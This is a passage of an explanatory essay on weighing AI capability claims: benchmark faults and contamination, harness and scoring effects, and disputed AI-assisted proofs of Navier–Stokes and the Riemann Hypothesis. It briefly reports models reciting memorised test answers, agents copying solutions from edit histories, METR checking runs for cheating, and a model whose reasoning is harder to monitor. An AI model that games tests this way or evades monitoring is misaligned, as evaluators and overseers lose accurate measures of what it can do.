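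Skeptics also use vague words. The AI Now Institute claims that AI cannot create and can only "reflect, compress, even remix" what people have already made. Human artists and scientists also build on earlier work, so the institute would need to say what a machine could produce that would count as creating. "Real understanding" is just as vague if a critic won't name a task that would demonstrate it. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, quoted by Common Dreams, wrote that "there is no risk superintelligence is coming", which puts the probability at zero without saying what would count as superintelligence or giving a date.

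Even a plain technical description can mislead. A language model does predict the next word, but in everyday English that sounds like guessing. Predicting the next line of a correct proof may require working out how the proof goes. Someone who dismisses a language model because it "just predicts the next word" relies on a double meaning, just as a company does when it calls its software an agent.

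Marcus came closer to a usable forecast when he set a deadline, saying that a singularity, if there ever is one, won't happen this decade. Anyone could score his forecast in 2030 if he also gave a probability and a way to measure whether technology had gone "beyond human control".

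## How do forecasters tell a credible capability claim from marketing?

Forecasters judge a capability claim by asking how likely the same evidence would be if the claim were false. Some models turn out to be less impressive than their developers advertised, so an announcement by itself is weak evidence. A good result is much stronger evidence when outsiders test the model on tasks it has never seen, because a weak model would probably fail.

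### How much should a piece of evidence count?

Bayes' rule puts this into numbers. In its simplest form,

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a 20% chance means odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. If a company would make the same announcement either way, the ratio is 1 and the announcement shouldn't change a forecaster's odds.

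Suppose a forecaster starts out 20% confident that a new model can do what its maker says. The numbers in this example are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

| Evidence | Chance if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Likelihood ratio | New odds | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company announces it | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 0.375 | 27% |
| Outsiders then replicate it | 80% | 5% | 16 | 6 | 86% |

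Nearly all of the increase comes from the replication. If the outsiders had tried and failed, the probability would have dropped from 27% to about 7%.

Multiplying the two ratios assumes that they are independent, meaning that once we know whether the claim is true, the announcement doesn't help predict the replication result. That assumption fails if the outsiders reuse the company's own test and the model was trained on the answers. A false claim might then survive replication 60% of the time instead of 5%, and the forecaster should give the claim only a 33% chance of being true. Ten news stories based on one press release have the same problem.

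Nobody knows these probabilities precisely. The checks below mostly help a forecaster estimate how easily a false claim could have produced the same score.

### Were the tasks sound, and had the model seen them?

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from open-source projects. The model gets a description of a bug and the unfixed code, then has to write a fix that passes hidden tests. AI companies quoted their scores on it for about a year and a half.

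OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped using this benchmark. OpenAI audited 138 problems that one of its older models had not solved consistently, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In one case, the hidden tests required a function named "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentioned, so many correct fixes would fail. OpenAI also got three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to recite parts of the problems or their solutions. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of one fix, including line numbers, from only the problem's ID.

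A model's score can be too low because the tests are bad, or too high because the model remembers the answers. The faulty problems in the audit come to about 82, or 16% of the full set, so a capable model that had never seen the answers would struggle to score much above 84%. The record was already 80.9%, and a score well above 84% would have been better evidence of memory than of skill.

OpenAI recommended a newer coding test, SWE-bench Pro, but later retracted the recommendation. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an AI-assisted review judged 200 of these tasks to be broken, while human engineers counted 249. A model with an 80.3% pass rate passes about 587 tasks, but by these counts only 531 or 482 were sound, so at least 56 of its passes, and perhaps more than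 100, must have been on broken tasks. Some tests accepted incomplete fixes. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' edit histories.

An outside programmer audited the whole set and reported in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable. This range is lower than OpenAI's figure, but it doesn't count tests that were too easy to pass.

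Correcting a test can also make AI look better. FrontierMath is a collection of very hard math problems with answers that a computer can check. Its maker, the research group Epoch AI, reports in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* that in June 2026 it corrected 135 problems and removed 12 others, together 42% of the original set. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores then rose across the board, while the ranking of the models stayed much the same. Anyone who had cited the old scores as proof of AI's limits was relying partly on wrong answer keys.

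### What software surrounded the model?

A harness is the software around a model during a test, including its tools, memory and instructions. ARC-AGI-3 shows how much the harness can matter. It is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which players have to work out the rules and the goal themselves, and humans can solve every game.

In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's new flagship model, in two harnesses. The standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other, called the Provider Adapter, uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between turns and to condense long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores at each level of reasoning effort, including these:

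| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored 34 points higher with its memory preserved and no reasoning effort than it did at maximum effort in the standard harness. Its best run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

Both results are real. The 99.9% better shows what a customer can get from Astra with OpenAI's software around it, while the 62.7% is better for comparing Astra with another model. News coverage often set Astra's 99.9% against the 7.8% scored by OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which used the standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that its own launch story made this mistake. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* puts the same two figures side by side in a table and mentions Astra's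 different harness in a footnote.

A like-for-like comparison still shows a large rise, from 7.8% to 62.7%. The headline exaggerated Astra's lead, but believing it would have been a smaller mistake than dismissing the whole result as a trick.

### How was the test scored?

OSWorld 2.0 tests whether AI agents can do long office jobs on a computer. In one task, the agent has to file an expense claim. It must find the right amount among messy receipts, check the order in an email account and a bank account, and react to a new email that arrives halfway through. A typical task takes a person about 1.6 hours.

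The test has two scores. Each task has about 27 checkpoints on average, and the share of the available credit that an agent earns on task i is sᵢ, between 0 and 1. *RSIAgent* (2026), a study that used the test, gives the formulas for N tasks:

Partial score = 100 × (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / N

Full completion = 100 × (number of tasks with sᵢ = 1) / N

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), by the test's creators, XLANG Lab and its collaborators, reports that the best agent at the time, Claude Opus 4.8, had a partial score of 54.8% but fully completed only 20.6% of tasks. Someone could use the first figure to claim that AI does more than half of office computer work, and the second, from the same run, to claim that it fails at four office jobs out of five.

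By November 2026, the best result listed on Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page was 77.67% partial and 44.33% full, for Claude Opus 5. The agent therefore earned 33.34 points of partial credit on the 55.67% of tasks it didn't finish, an average of about 60% on each. An employer would get 44 of every 100 jobs back finished and the other 56 roughly three-fifths done, without necessarily knowing which were which. The partial score gives some indication of how much the agent helps if someone has to check everything anyway, but full completion matters more for work that nobody will check.

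The same page lists another run of Claude Opus 5 at the same effort setting with only 31.43% full completion, and doesn't explain the difference. Changes to the test may explain it. Steel, a vendor that keeps a list of published scores, warns that the June and August versions have different tasks and grading.

OpenAI's 72.6% for Astra is a partial score on the 82 of 108 tasks that work without internet access. OpenAI labels the score correctly in its results table but reports it without those qualifications in the main text of the announcement. Epoch AI charts full completion instead.

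### How many attempts did it take, and at what cost?

When a company announces that its AI has solved a famous problem, people rarely learn how many other problems the AI tried. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, quote the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint about such results: "Successes are announced and failures are not." They compare an announced solution to a numerator without a denominator.

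The test counts all the problems attempted as well as those solved. Bloom chose 68 conjectures posed or popularized by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved as of August 2026 and important enough that a solution would deserve a paper in a leading journal. A model gets one attempt at each, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and must write a proof that a computer can check. Astra solved 2 of the 68, and the four other models tested solved none.

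Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and different setups. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that Astra solved 5 of the 68 problems at least once, and that the total cost rose from about $20,000 to more than $220,000. One successful attempt cost $363, so a company could truthfully announce that its model had solved an open problem for that amount. Counting the failed attempts, the five solutions cost about $44,000 each, which may still be cheap for a result mathematicians have wanted for decades.

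Repeated attempts can make an unreliable system look reliable. If a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in 20 attempts is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

Attempts at a task often aren't independent. OpenAI reports that, on a test of analyzing software without its source code, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of tasks on the first attempt and 68.7% within four. If every attempt at every task had a 55.9% chance of success, four attempts would have solved 96%. Sol must have had almost no chance of solving many of the tasks, however often it tried. A claim that gives both figures is therefore much more informative than one that gives only the higher figure.

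### Who ran the test, and who paid for it?

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath's development and has exclusive access to some of the problems. This makes a high score by an OpenAI model somewhat less convincing, though it doesn't mean that OpenAI trained its models on them. Scores by other companies' models help show how much this access matters. In June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led FrontierMath with 88% on the hardest tier, so privileged access can't be the main reason that models do well on it.

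Companies' own scores are sometimes accurate. On OSWorld 2.0, OpenAI reported a partial score of 62.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and Snorkel AI, which helped develop the test, measured 62.72%. Anthropic's figure for Claude Opus 4.8 was 55.7%, within a point of what the test's creators found. These two matches are weak evidence that invented numbers are a smaller problem than the choice of test and settings. Anthropic also published a 77.9% partial score for Claude Fable 5.1 and disclosed that it had modified the tasks and the grading. That figure may be honest, but forecasters can't fairly compare it with scores from the official version.

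An unflattering result deserves more trust than a flattering one from the same company. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 57.2% on a well-known exam of expert knowledge, below Claude Fable 5.1's 65.0%. It also says Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. A company has little reason to publish such claims if they aren't true, so they are strong evidence.

Only the company can give outside testers access to a new model before release. The UK AI Security Institute had early access to Claude Mythos, for example, and Epoch AI tested a pre-release version of Astra. A tester who hopes for early access to the next model may hesitate to annoy the company, so readers should look for testers who publish bad results as well as good ones. Epoch AI published a poor result for Astra, 3% on the Erdős problems.

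Checking can also be slow and expensive, especially when no program can grade the answers. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* describes a test for which an independent team collected problems from mathematicians in many fields and paid experts to spend two days at Harvard grading the AI systems' answers.

### Does the ability carry over to useful work?

Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on an improved version of the original OSWorld test of computer use. A typical task in the original test takes a person about two minutes. The same model completed 20.6% of the much longer tasks in OSWorld 2.0, so the first score alone might make AI seem closer to mastering computer use than it is. XLANG Lab and its collaborators found that agents usually handled individual steps well, but over a long job they forgot instructions, missed new information, guessed when they should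 have asked, and didn't check their work.

Even success at realistic tasks may not lead to a matching increase in finished products. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Writing code is one step in making software, and people still have to decide what to build, review the code and fix what breaks. If those steps don't get faster, they limit how much software gets released. A 30% increase in releases would still be a large effect for any technology, but it is smaller than a reader would expect after hearing that coding activity had nearly tripled.

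Narayanan and Kapoor would expect a gap like this. The gap matters more for forecasting economic growth than for forecasting how fast AI companies can improve their own models.

### Do claims that AI can't do something pass the same checks?

A single verified success shows that a system can do a task at least sometimes. A failure is harder to interpret, because the tester may have used an old model, given it poor instructions or set it an unfair task.

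Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has some ability. A model without the ability would fail a test of it 95% of the time. If the test is quick and careless, a model that has the ability might fail 40% of the time, and a failure should lower the forecaster's estimate only to about 30%. If the test is thorough and a capable model would fail just 5% of the time, a failure should lower the estimate to 5%.

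Getting a model to show what it can do is called elicitation, and weak elicitation is a common reason for mistaken negative claims. Someone who had tested Astra on ARC-AGI-3 only in the standard harness at low effort would have seen a score of 17.5% and might have concluded that it was bad at unfamiliar games. In a different harness, at the same effort, it scored 98.0%. Asking the right question matters too. In August, OpenAI announced that Astra had solved ten open mathematics problems. A commentator quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* then said that two older models could also solve at least one of them in an ordinary chat. Those models may have had the ability for months before anyone thought to ask, though whoever asked them had the advantage of already knowing that an AI could solve the problem.

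Claims about what AI can't do go out of date quickly. The highest published full-completion rate on OSWorld 2.0 more than doubled between June and November 2026. All 68 Erdős conjectures in Epoch AI's test were open in August, and Astra had solved five when Epoch AI announced the test on 1 September. By 29 October, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) page, people and AI systems had solved 17, many of them in a single release of proofs by OpenAI.

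The Erdős test is also unfair to AI in one respect, as Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge. A model might find a correct proof and still fail because it couldn't translate the proof into computer-checkable form within its budget. When an OpenAI model settled the unit distance problem in May, its proof was 18 pages long, but the computer-checkable version that followed had 1.2 million lines of code. Most of that code was needed to prove an earlier result that the written proof could cite.

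Enthusiasts can abuse these points by blaming every failure on bad prompting. The best protection is a tester who has tried hard to make the system succeed. XLANG Lab and its collaborators let agents take up to 150, 300 or 500 steps on each task. GPT-5.5 completed 13% of the tasks at every limit, which is good evidence that it wasn't failing just because it ran out of steps. They also had people complete each task to confirm that it was possible. Their claim that GPT-5.5 couldn't reliably do long office jobs was therefore credible, though it is weak evidence about that model's successors.

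### What can't these checks settle?

Outsiders can't run a model that a company hasn't released. They can sometimes check its output, such as a mathematical proof, but not how often it fails or how much help it had. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* points out that Noam Brown of OpenAI acknowledged failed attempts at other major problems, but the company didn't disclose how many. Although a correct proof is excellent evidence that the model can solve that problem, it is rather poor evidence of how the model would do on another.

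OpenAI reports that Astra misbehaved in 2.4% of cases on an internal test of safe computer use, against 22.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the test is sound, that is a large improvement. But outsiders can't inspect the tasks for the kinds of fault that OpenAI's engineers found in SWE-bench, so a forecaster should give the result only a little more weight than an ordinary announcement. The result deserves more weight if outsiders have repeatedly confirmed the company's earlier internal results.

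A test also stops being informative once models get nearly everything right. In OpenAI's table, five models score between 97.5% and 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, the oldest test in the ARC series, which is too close to show which is best. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, Astra scored 97.6%, which matches 40 of the 41 private problems. That score indicates Astra's minimum ability but not its maximum, since Astra might be barely good enough for those problems or far better than they require.

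A perfect score also doesn't prove that a model has general intelligence. ARC Prize calls Astra's results a major milestone but doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, because ARC Prize's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of what people do. Once models score at or near the maximum on a test, forecasters can only guess how much further the models have advanced until somebody builds a harder test.

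## What happened to three claims of mathematical discovery?

In October 2025 OpenAI staff said that GPT-5 had solved open problems in mathematics, then withdrew the claim because the solutions were already in print. In September 2026 OpenAI said its agents had settled the Navier–Stokes problem. That claim was probably true, but it started a fight over credit. In November a mathematician at Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, which passed about the strictest checks available. All three announcements made the company involved look good, so a reader who judged them by motive alone would have treated them alike.

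### The Erdős problems

Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, wrote on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by Paul Erdős and made progress on 11 more. The problems came from a website run by Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who later chose the conjectures for Epoch AI's Erdős test. Bloom called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation". His site lists a problem as open if he doesn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found published papers that he had missed. Weil deleted the post. His colleague Sébastien Bubeck, who had also promoted the result, conceded that the solutions were all in the existing literature, though he pointed out that searching it is hard.

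Weil was wrong about who had solved the problems first. Emailing Bloom would have revealed the mistake, but checking the reasoning would not have, because an old proof is as valid as a new one.

Real discoveries followed the embarrassment. By January 2026, according to Lean's news page, people working with AI had solved Erdős problems that were still open. Physics World describes a later case in which a language model solved one that mathematicians had failed to solve for 60 years. Its solution took less than a page and did not use the probability theory Erdős had started from. After OpenAI's unit distance result in May, human researchers took only a week to adapt the technique and disprove another major conjecture, according to The Decoder. That suggests the technique was new to them, unlike GPT-5's finds in October.

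### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f, with ∇·u = 0

Here u is the fluid's velocity at each point, p its pressure, ν its viscosity (internal friction) and f any outside force. The term (u·∇)u can concentrate motion into ever smaller and faster swirls, while νΔu spreads the energy out and damps the motion. Hindustan Times' *For 90 years, nobody could prove fluid equations always work* explains that in 1934 Jean Leray proved that a smooth flow stays smooth for at least a short time. Nobody could prove that it stays smooth forever. The alternative is a "blow-up", in which the equations give an infinite speed at some point. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for an answer, as it does for each of its seven Millennium Prize Problems.

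On 8 September OpenAI announced that it had found a blow-up. Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'* reports that about 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours and exchanged 2.7 million messages. After roughly 50 hours the agents had blow-ups for the Euler equations, the simpler case with no viscosity, and then moved on to the full problem. OpenAI said a customer would have paid about $15 million for a similar effort.

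Under the prize rules, a proof of any one of four statements would qualify. OpenAI claimed to have proved the two that allow a smooth outside force, one for a fluid filling infinite space and the other for a fluid in a box whose opposite sides join up. Its result therefore doesn't show whether a fluid with no outside force (f = 0) can blow up.

OpenAI said it had checked the proof in Lean, a programming language for verifying mathematics, but outsiders had to take its word for this. On the day of the announcement, Stan (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof* that OpenAI had announced its result on a press call, while two mathematicians with a related result had published files that anyone could run. By late November the newsletter Understanding AI was describing the problem as solved. OpenAI has said it won't claim the prize.

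The two mathematicians were Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic but was collaborating in his own time. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's breakthrough solution for the elusive Navier-Stokes problem overshadowed by plagiarism controversy* (2026) gives their side. By 15 August they had found blow-ups in the Euler equations and another simplified system, both with a smooth outside force, and a week later they had verified them in Lean. Buckmaster says that OpenAI turned to the problem only after hearing about their work, and that its staff pressed him to leave Alpöge off a paper because Alpöge worked for a rival. Bubeck, one of the people Buckmaster spoke to, called the allegations "false and inflammatory".

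Buckmaster and Alpöge had put their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. According to Engadget's *What's going on with OpenAI and the Navier-Stokes controversy?*, Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI's model had seen them. OpenAI told him that the model did not look up user data, but did not tell him whether it had been trained on their Codex sessions. Even by his account, OpenAI went further than he and Alpöge had. But picking an approach that works is a large part of solving a problem like this, and only OpenAI's records could show where its agents got their approach.

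On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a solution of their own, which Understanding AI calls stronger than OpenAI's. It got little attention because Alpöge released something bigger on the same day.

### The Riemann Hypothesis

The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which for large enough s is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

and which mathematicians extend to nearly all complex numbers. The function equals zero at the negative even integers. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. If so, the primes can never stray far from a standard estimate of how many there are. There are 78,498 primes up to a million, and the estimate is too high by about 130. The hypothesis implies that the error there can't exceed about 550, and it gives a similar limit for larger numbers, however large.

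In August, Anthropic (2026) reported that Claude tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis and failed. Claude did raise the known lower bound on the proportion of zeros with real part 1/2 from 41.6% to 67.2%. Scientific American judged the problem "no closer to being solved". That was a fair reading of the result, but Alpöge had a proof about three months later.

He built on a method Sergei Stepanov used in 1969 for a similar statement in a simpler setting. In outline, to count the solutions of an equation, one builds a polynomial that is zero m times over at each solution. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counting repeats, so the number of solutions N obeys

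N ≤ D/m.

Counting repeats requires calculus, which doesn't work on whole numbers. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge got around this by linking a series of mathematical transformations, and that Claude determined how many he needed. According to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* ("Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis shortened by 99.6%"), a later analysis by Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo found that the proof centers on a similar tension between how divisible certain objects are and how large they can be. As a simple example, a positive whole number divisible by 1,000 can't be smaller than 1,000.

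### How can anyone check 17 million lines?

Alpöge published a four-page note and about 17.4 million lines of Lean code, but no paper. Microsoft developed Lean in the early 2010s to check that software works as intended. A Lean proof breaks an argument into tiny steps, each of which applies a fixed rule to something already established. A small program called the kernel checks the steps one at a time, so a proof of 17 million lines takes longer to check than one of 17 lines but involves the same kind of work. Language models sometimes make things up, but the kernel rejects any step that doesn't follow.

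On 12 November, eight days before the release, a post on the blog of Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, listed four criteria for accepting such a proof. On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities reported in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that Alpöge's proof met all four. Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics.

| Criterion | How the communities checked it | What could otherwise go wrong |
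|---|---|---|
| The statement is correct | Experts had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis | The code proves something else under a famous name |
| The code compiles | Dozens of people built it and got the same exported proof | Files are missing or broken |
| The theorem matches the statement | Two tools compared it with a separate file that relies only on Mathlib | The author has redefined a symbol, so the theorem only looks right |
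| The proof is valid | Lean's kernel and several independent checkers accepted it | The proof has a gap, or one checker has a bug |

The criteria about the statement are easy to underrate. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that anyone can write a complicated statement, name it "TheRiemannHypothesis" and prove that instead. Lean would accept the proof, even though it would be worthless as a proof of the actual Riemann hypothesis.

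Bugs are also a danger. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes how the security firm got Lean to display its marks of approval beside a nonsense proof in September. When asked for a short piece of text at an extremely distant position, Lean's logical definition returned nothing, while its compiled code returned the whole text. The firm could use that contradiction to "prove" anything. The kernel was not at fault, and a list of the proof's assumptions exposed the trick because it included an extra assumption that the compiled code was correct.

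Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran that check on Alpöge's proof and found that it relies only on Lean's three standard assumptions, according to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) ("Riemann Hypothesis proof completed with Claude, Lean verification finished"). He compiled all 175,187 files. One independent checker accepted the proof in about 28 minutes and another in just over three. The faster one, con-leche, comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof if standard set theory is sound.

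Even a proof that passes Lean's strictest checks requires some trust. Lean's manual lists what could still go wrong, including a flaw in Lean's logic, a bug shared by every checker, or a human mistake in the statement being proved. These possibilities are remote for a statement that specialists had examined long before anyone had a proof to promote.

### What Lean doesn't certify

Lean can't show who had the ideas in a proof. In September dozens of Claude agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean proving Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles had proved in the 1990s. Buzzard, who holds a grant to do the same job, compiled the code himself. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports his view that we learn nothing about mathematics from it. Lean's check gives the same result for the Fermat code, which translated a known proof, as for the Riemann code, which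 contains a new one.

Lean also can't measure Claude's share of the work. The main evidence for that is the note by Alpöge, who works for the company that sells Claude. He writes that he guided the work to the right starting point and that near the end Claude "far outpaced me". He admits that he isn't yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out, and that his description of them "might make zero sense". This admission makes his account more believable, but his lack of expertise means he can't fully judge what Claude did.

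Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" and objected to people who said AI had done it alone. He thinks current AI couldn't have. Claude's failure in August gives this view some support, though Alpöge may have used a better model. Alpöge used an internal version of Claude, so outsiders can't test this by giving the same model the problem without him. So far, the public evidence shows that an exceptional number theorist with an unreleased model can do this in about six weeks.

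### A convenient date

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November, the day before Alpöge released the proof (WGCU, *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO*, 2026; CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), citing the Associated Press, reports that he made the discovery late on 15 November and, given the coming listing, asked Dario Amodei whether he could announce it. In his note, Alpöge calls the timing "horrible" and says a cynical reading of it is false.

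The news was useful to Anthropic in its first week on the stock market, though it would have been more useful a few days earlier, before the company sold its shares at $83 each. That motive hardly affects how likely the proof is to be right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that only one claimed proof in a thousand is correct and that a wrong one has a one-in-a-million chance of passing every check. The odds that a proof that passes is correct are then about 1,000 to 1. If the stock listing made a false claim ten times as likely, the odds would still be about 100 to 1. Motive deserves much more weight in judging how much of the work Claude did, because a proof checker can't verify that.

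### Objections and later developments

*The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman* (Singal, 2026) describes a self-identified graduate student in physics who announced a potentially fatal flaw in the proof on the day of the release and kept insisting on it after the Lean and Mathlib statement. Her claims spread widely through accounts with large followings, though experts had checked the proof and found nothing wrong. These skeptics passed on a claim they wanted to be true without asking who had checked it, which is what they accuse the industry of doing.

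Mathematicians had better complaints. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* quotes two of them. Maksym Radziwiłł said that mathematics is about asking "why?" and that the proof doesn't answer this at all, and Andrew Granville called the release "garbled". They wanted an explanation, which a certificate doesn't provide, and weren't saying the hypothesis might be false.

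Marcus made a related point when he called the proof, at 250,000 pages, "hardly elegant". Alpöge had given that figure in his note, but on 23 November he said it was a joke and apologized. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that on 25 November a team at Anthropic, again using Claude, published a version of about 300,000 lines meant to be easier to read and another of about 76,000. Rubinstein finished checking the compact version on 26 November and found no errors. More than 99% of the original code was therefore unnecessary, and its size was a poor measure of the argument's depth.

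Explanations are coming more slowly. Root.cz lists written accounts of 1,155 and 1,687 pages, both produced with a lot of help from AI. Independent human readers have not fully reviewed either one. On 29 November the company Axiom Math announced an extension to further zeta functions. Its code compiles but assumes three outside theorems, and someone still has to check that the code states them correctly. Until then, the extension has much weaker support than Alpöge's proof.

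The Clay institute has not decided about the prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, said the rules "were drawn up in a pre-AI era", according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The rules require publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years.

A second possible proof became public on 20 November. Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, had spent almost 12 years on a manuscript of about 940 pages that uses a different approach and no AI. Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* quotes Masullo's former thesis adviser, Brian Conrad of Stanford, who finds it credible and without major gaps. Masullo says it is "in no way" fit for submission. If his proof is correct, people may understand it long before they understand Alpöge's, but for now they have much less reason to be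 sure of it. Conrad also called it "frankly completely outrageous" that Alpöge released a proof he didn't fully understand.

### Is it a warning sign?

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks the proof is a sign of danger, and gives two reasons in a statement quoted by the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz. First, people had named the Riemann Hypothesis in advance, more often than any other result, as the sign of dangerously advanced AI, so nobody can say that AI just solved a famous problem that happened to be easy. Second, he expects the methods to work on "anything you can definitely test", which he thinks includes making AI better at making AI. He compares the news to a private company announcing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%, which is not yet weapons-grade.

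Naming the problem in advance answers the charge of choosing an easy target, but it doesn't make the problem a good test of danger. Understanding AI traces part of the problem's symbolic role to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which an AI told to prove the hypothesis pursues that harmless goal by destructive means, turning the solar system into computing hardware. The real proof required no such means, and it came from a collaboration in which a person set the direction.

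Understanding AI also sets out the opposing view, that this kind of intelligence may not extend far beyond abstract fields like math and coding. AI might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. In the best published result on OSWorld 2.0, the AI left most of the office tasks unfinished, which is some evidence of such a gap. Marcus likewise says the proof doesn't mean that AGI has arrived. But Yudkowsky could accept all of this, because his argument concerns only tasks with a definite test, and an AI that can't plan a wedding might still be able to improve its successor.

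The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether AI research is like mathematics. Some of it is, such as making a program run faster, because a computer can measure the result in minutes. But testing a new way to train a large model can take weeks and a lot of money, and the result may be ambiguous. No proof checker can verify that the model will behave well once customers have it.

The uranium comparison hides this disagreement. Physicists can calculate that most of the work of making weapons-grade uranium is done by the time it reaches 15% enrichment. Nobody can make that calculation for AI, so although the proof shows that AI has advanced a lot, we can't tell from it how far AI is from the danger Yudkowsky has in mind.

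## How does evidence about AI become a date?

Forecasters usually get a date by measuring what AI can do now, estimating how fast that is growing, and calculating when it will reach a chosen level. METR's measurements of software tasks suggest that AI will be able to do a month of skilled work sometime between January 2027 and January 2028. Superintelligence is a much higher bar, and forecasters can't date it by extending a trend alone. They also have to judge how AI will affect AI research and whether progress on software will carry over to everything else.

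### How METR measures a time horizon

A time horizon measures how hard a task a model can do, not how long the model can run on its own. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR pays people with experience in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to do a task as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed.
2. An AI agent attempts each task six times. A program scores the results, and reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated.
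3. METR fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the length of the task.
4. It reads off the length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%.

If t is the time a person needs and h is the 50% horizon, the curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where k controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

The time horizon depends heavily on the success rate required. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%. Those two points determine the whole curve, which implies a 99% horizon of about seven seconds. That number shouldn't be taken literally, because METR says it would need many more tasks, and very short ones, to measure 99% reliability. But it lends some support to Marcus's complaint, in *Misplaced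 panic over AI progress*, that a graph based on 50% success gives no information about reliable performance.

A model's chance of success can also vary widely among tasks near its 50% horizon. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

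### From a horizon to a date

If the horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, then

waiting time = doubling time × log₂(target / current).

The logarithm gives the number of doublings that remain. METR estimated in the spring of 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview, which it had tested in March, had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. From 16 hours, a working month of about 167 hours is about 3.4 doublings away (log₂(167/16)), and a working year of 2,000 hours is about 7 doublings away.

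| Doubling time | Month-long tasks | Year-long tasks |
|---|---|---|
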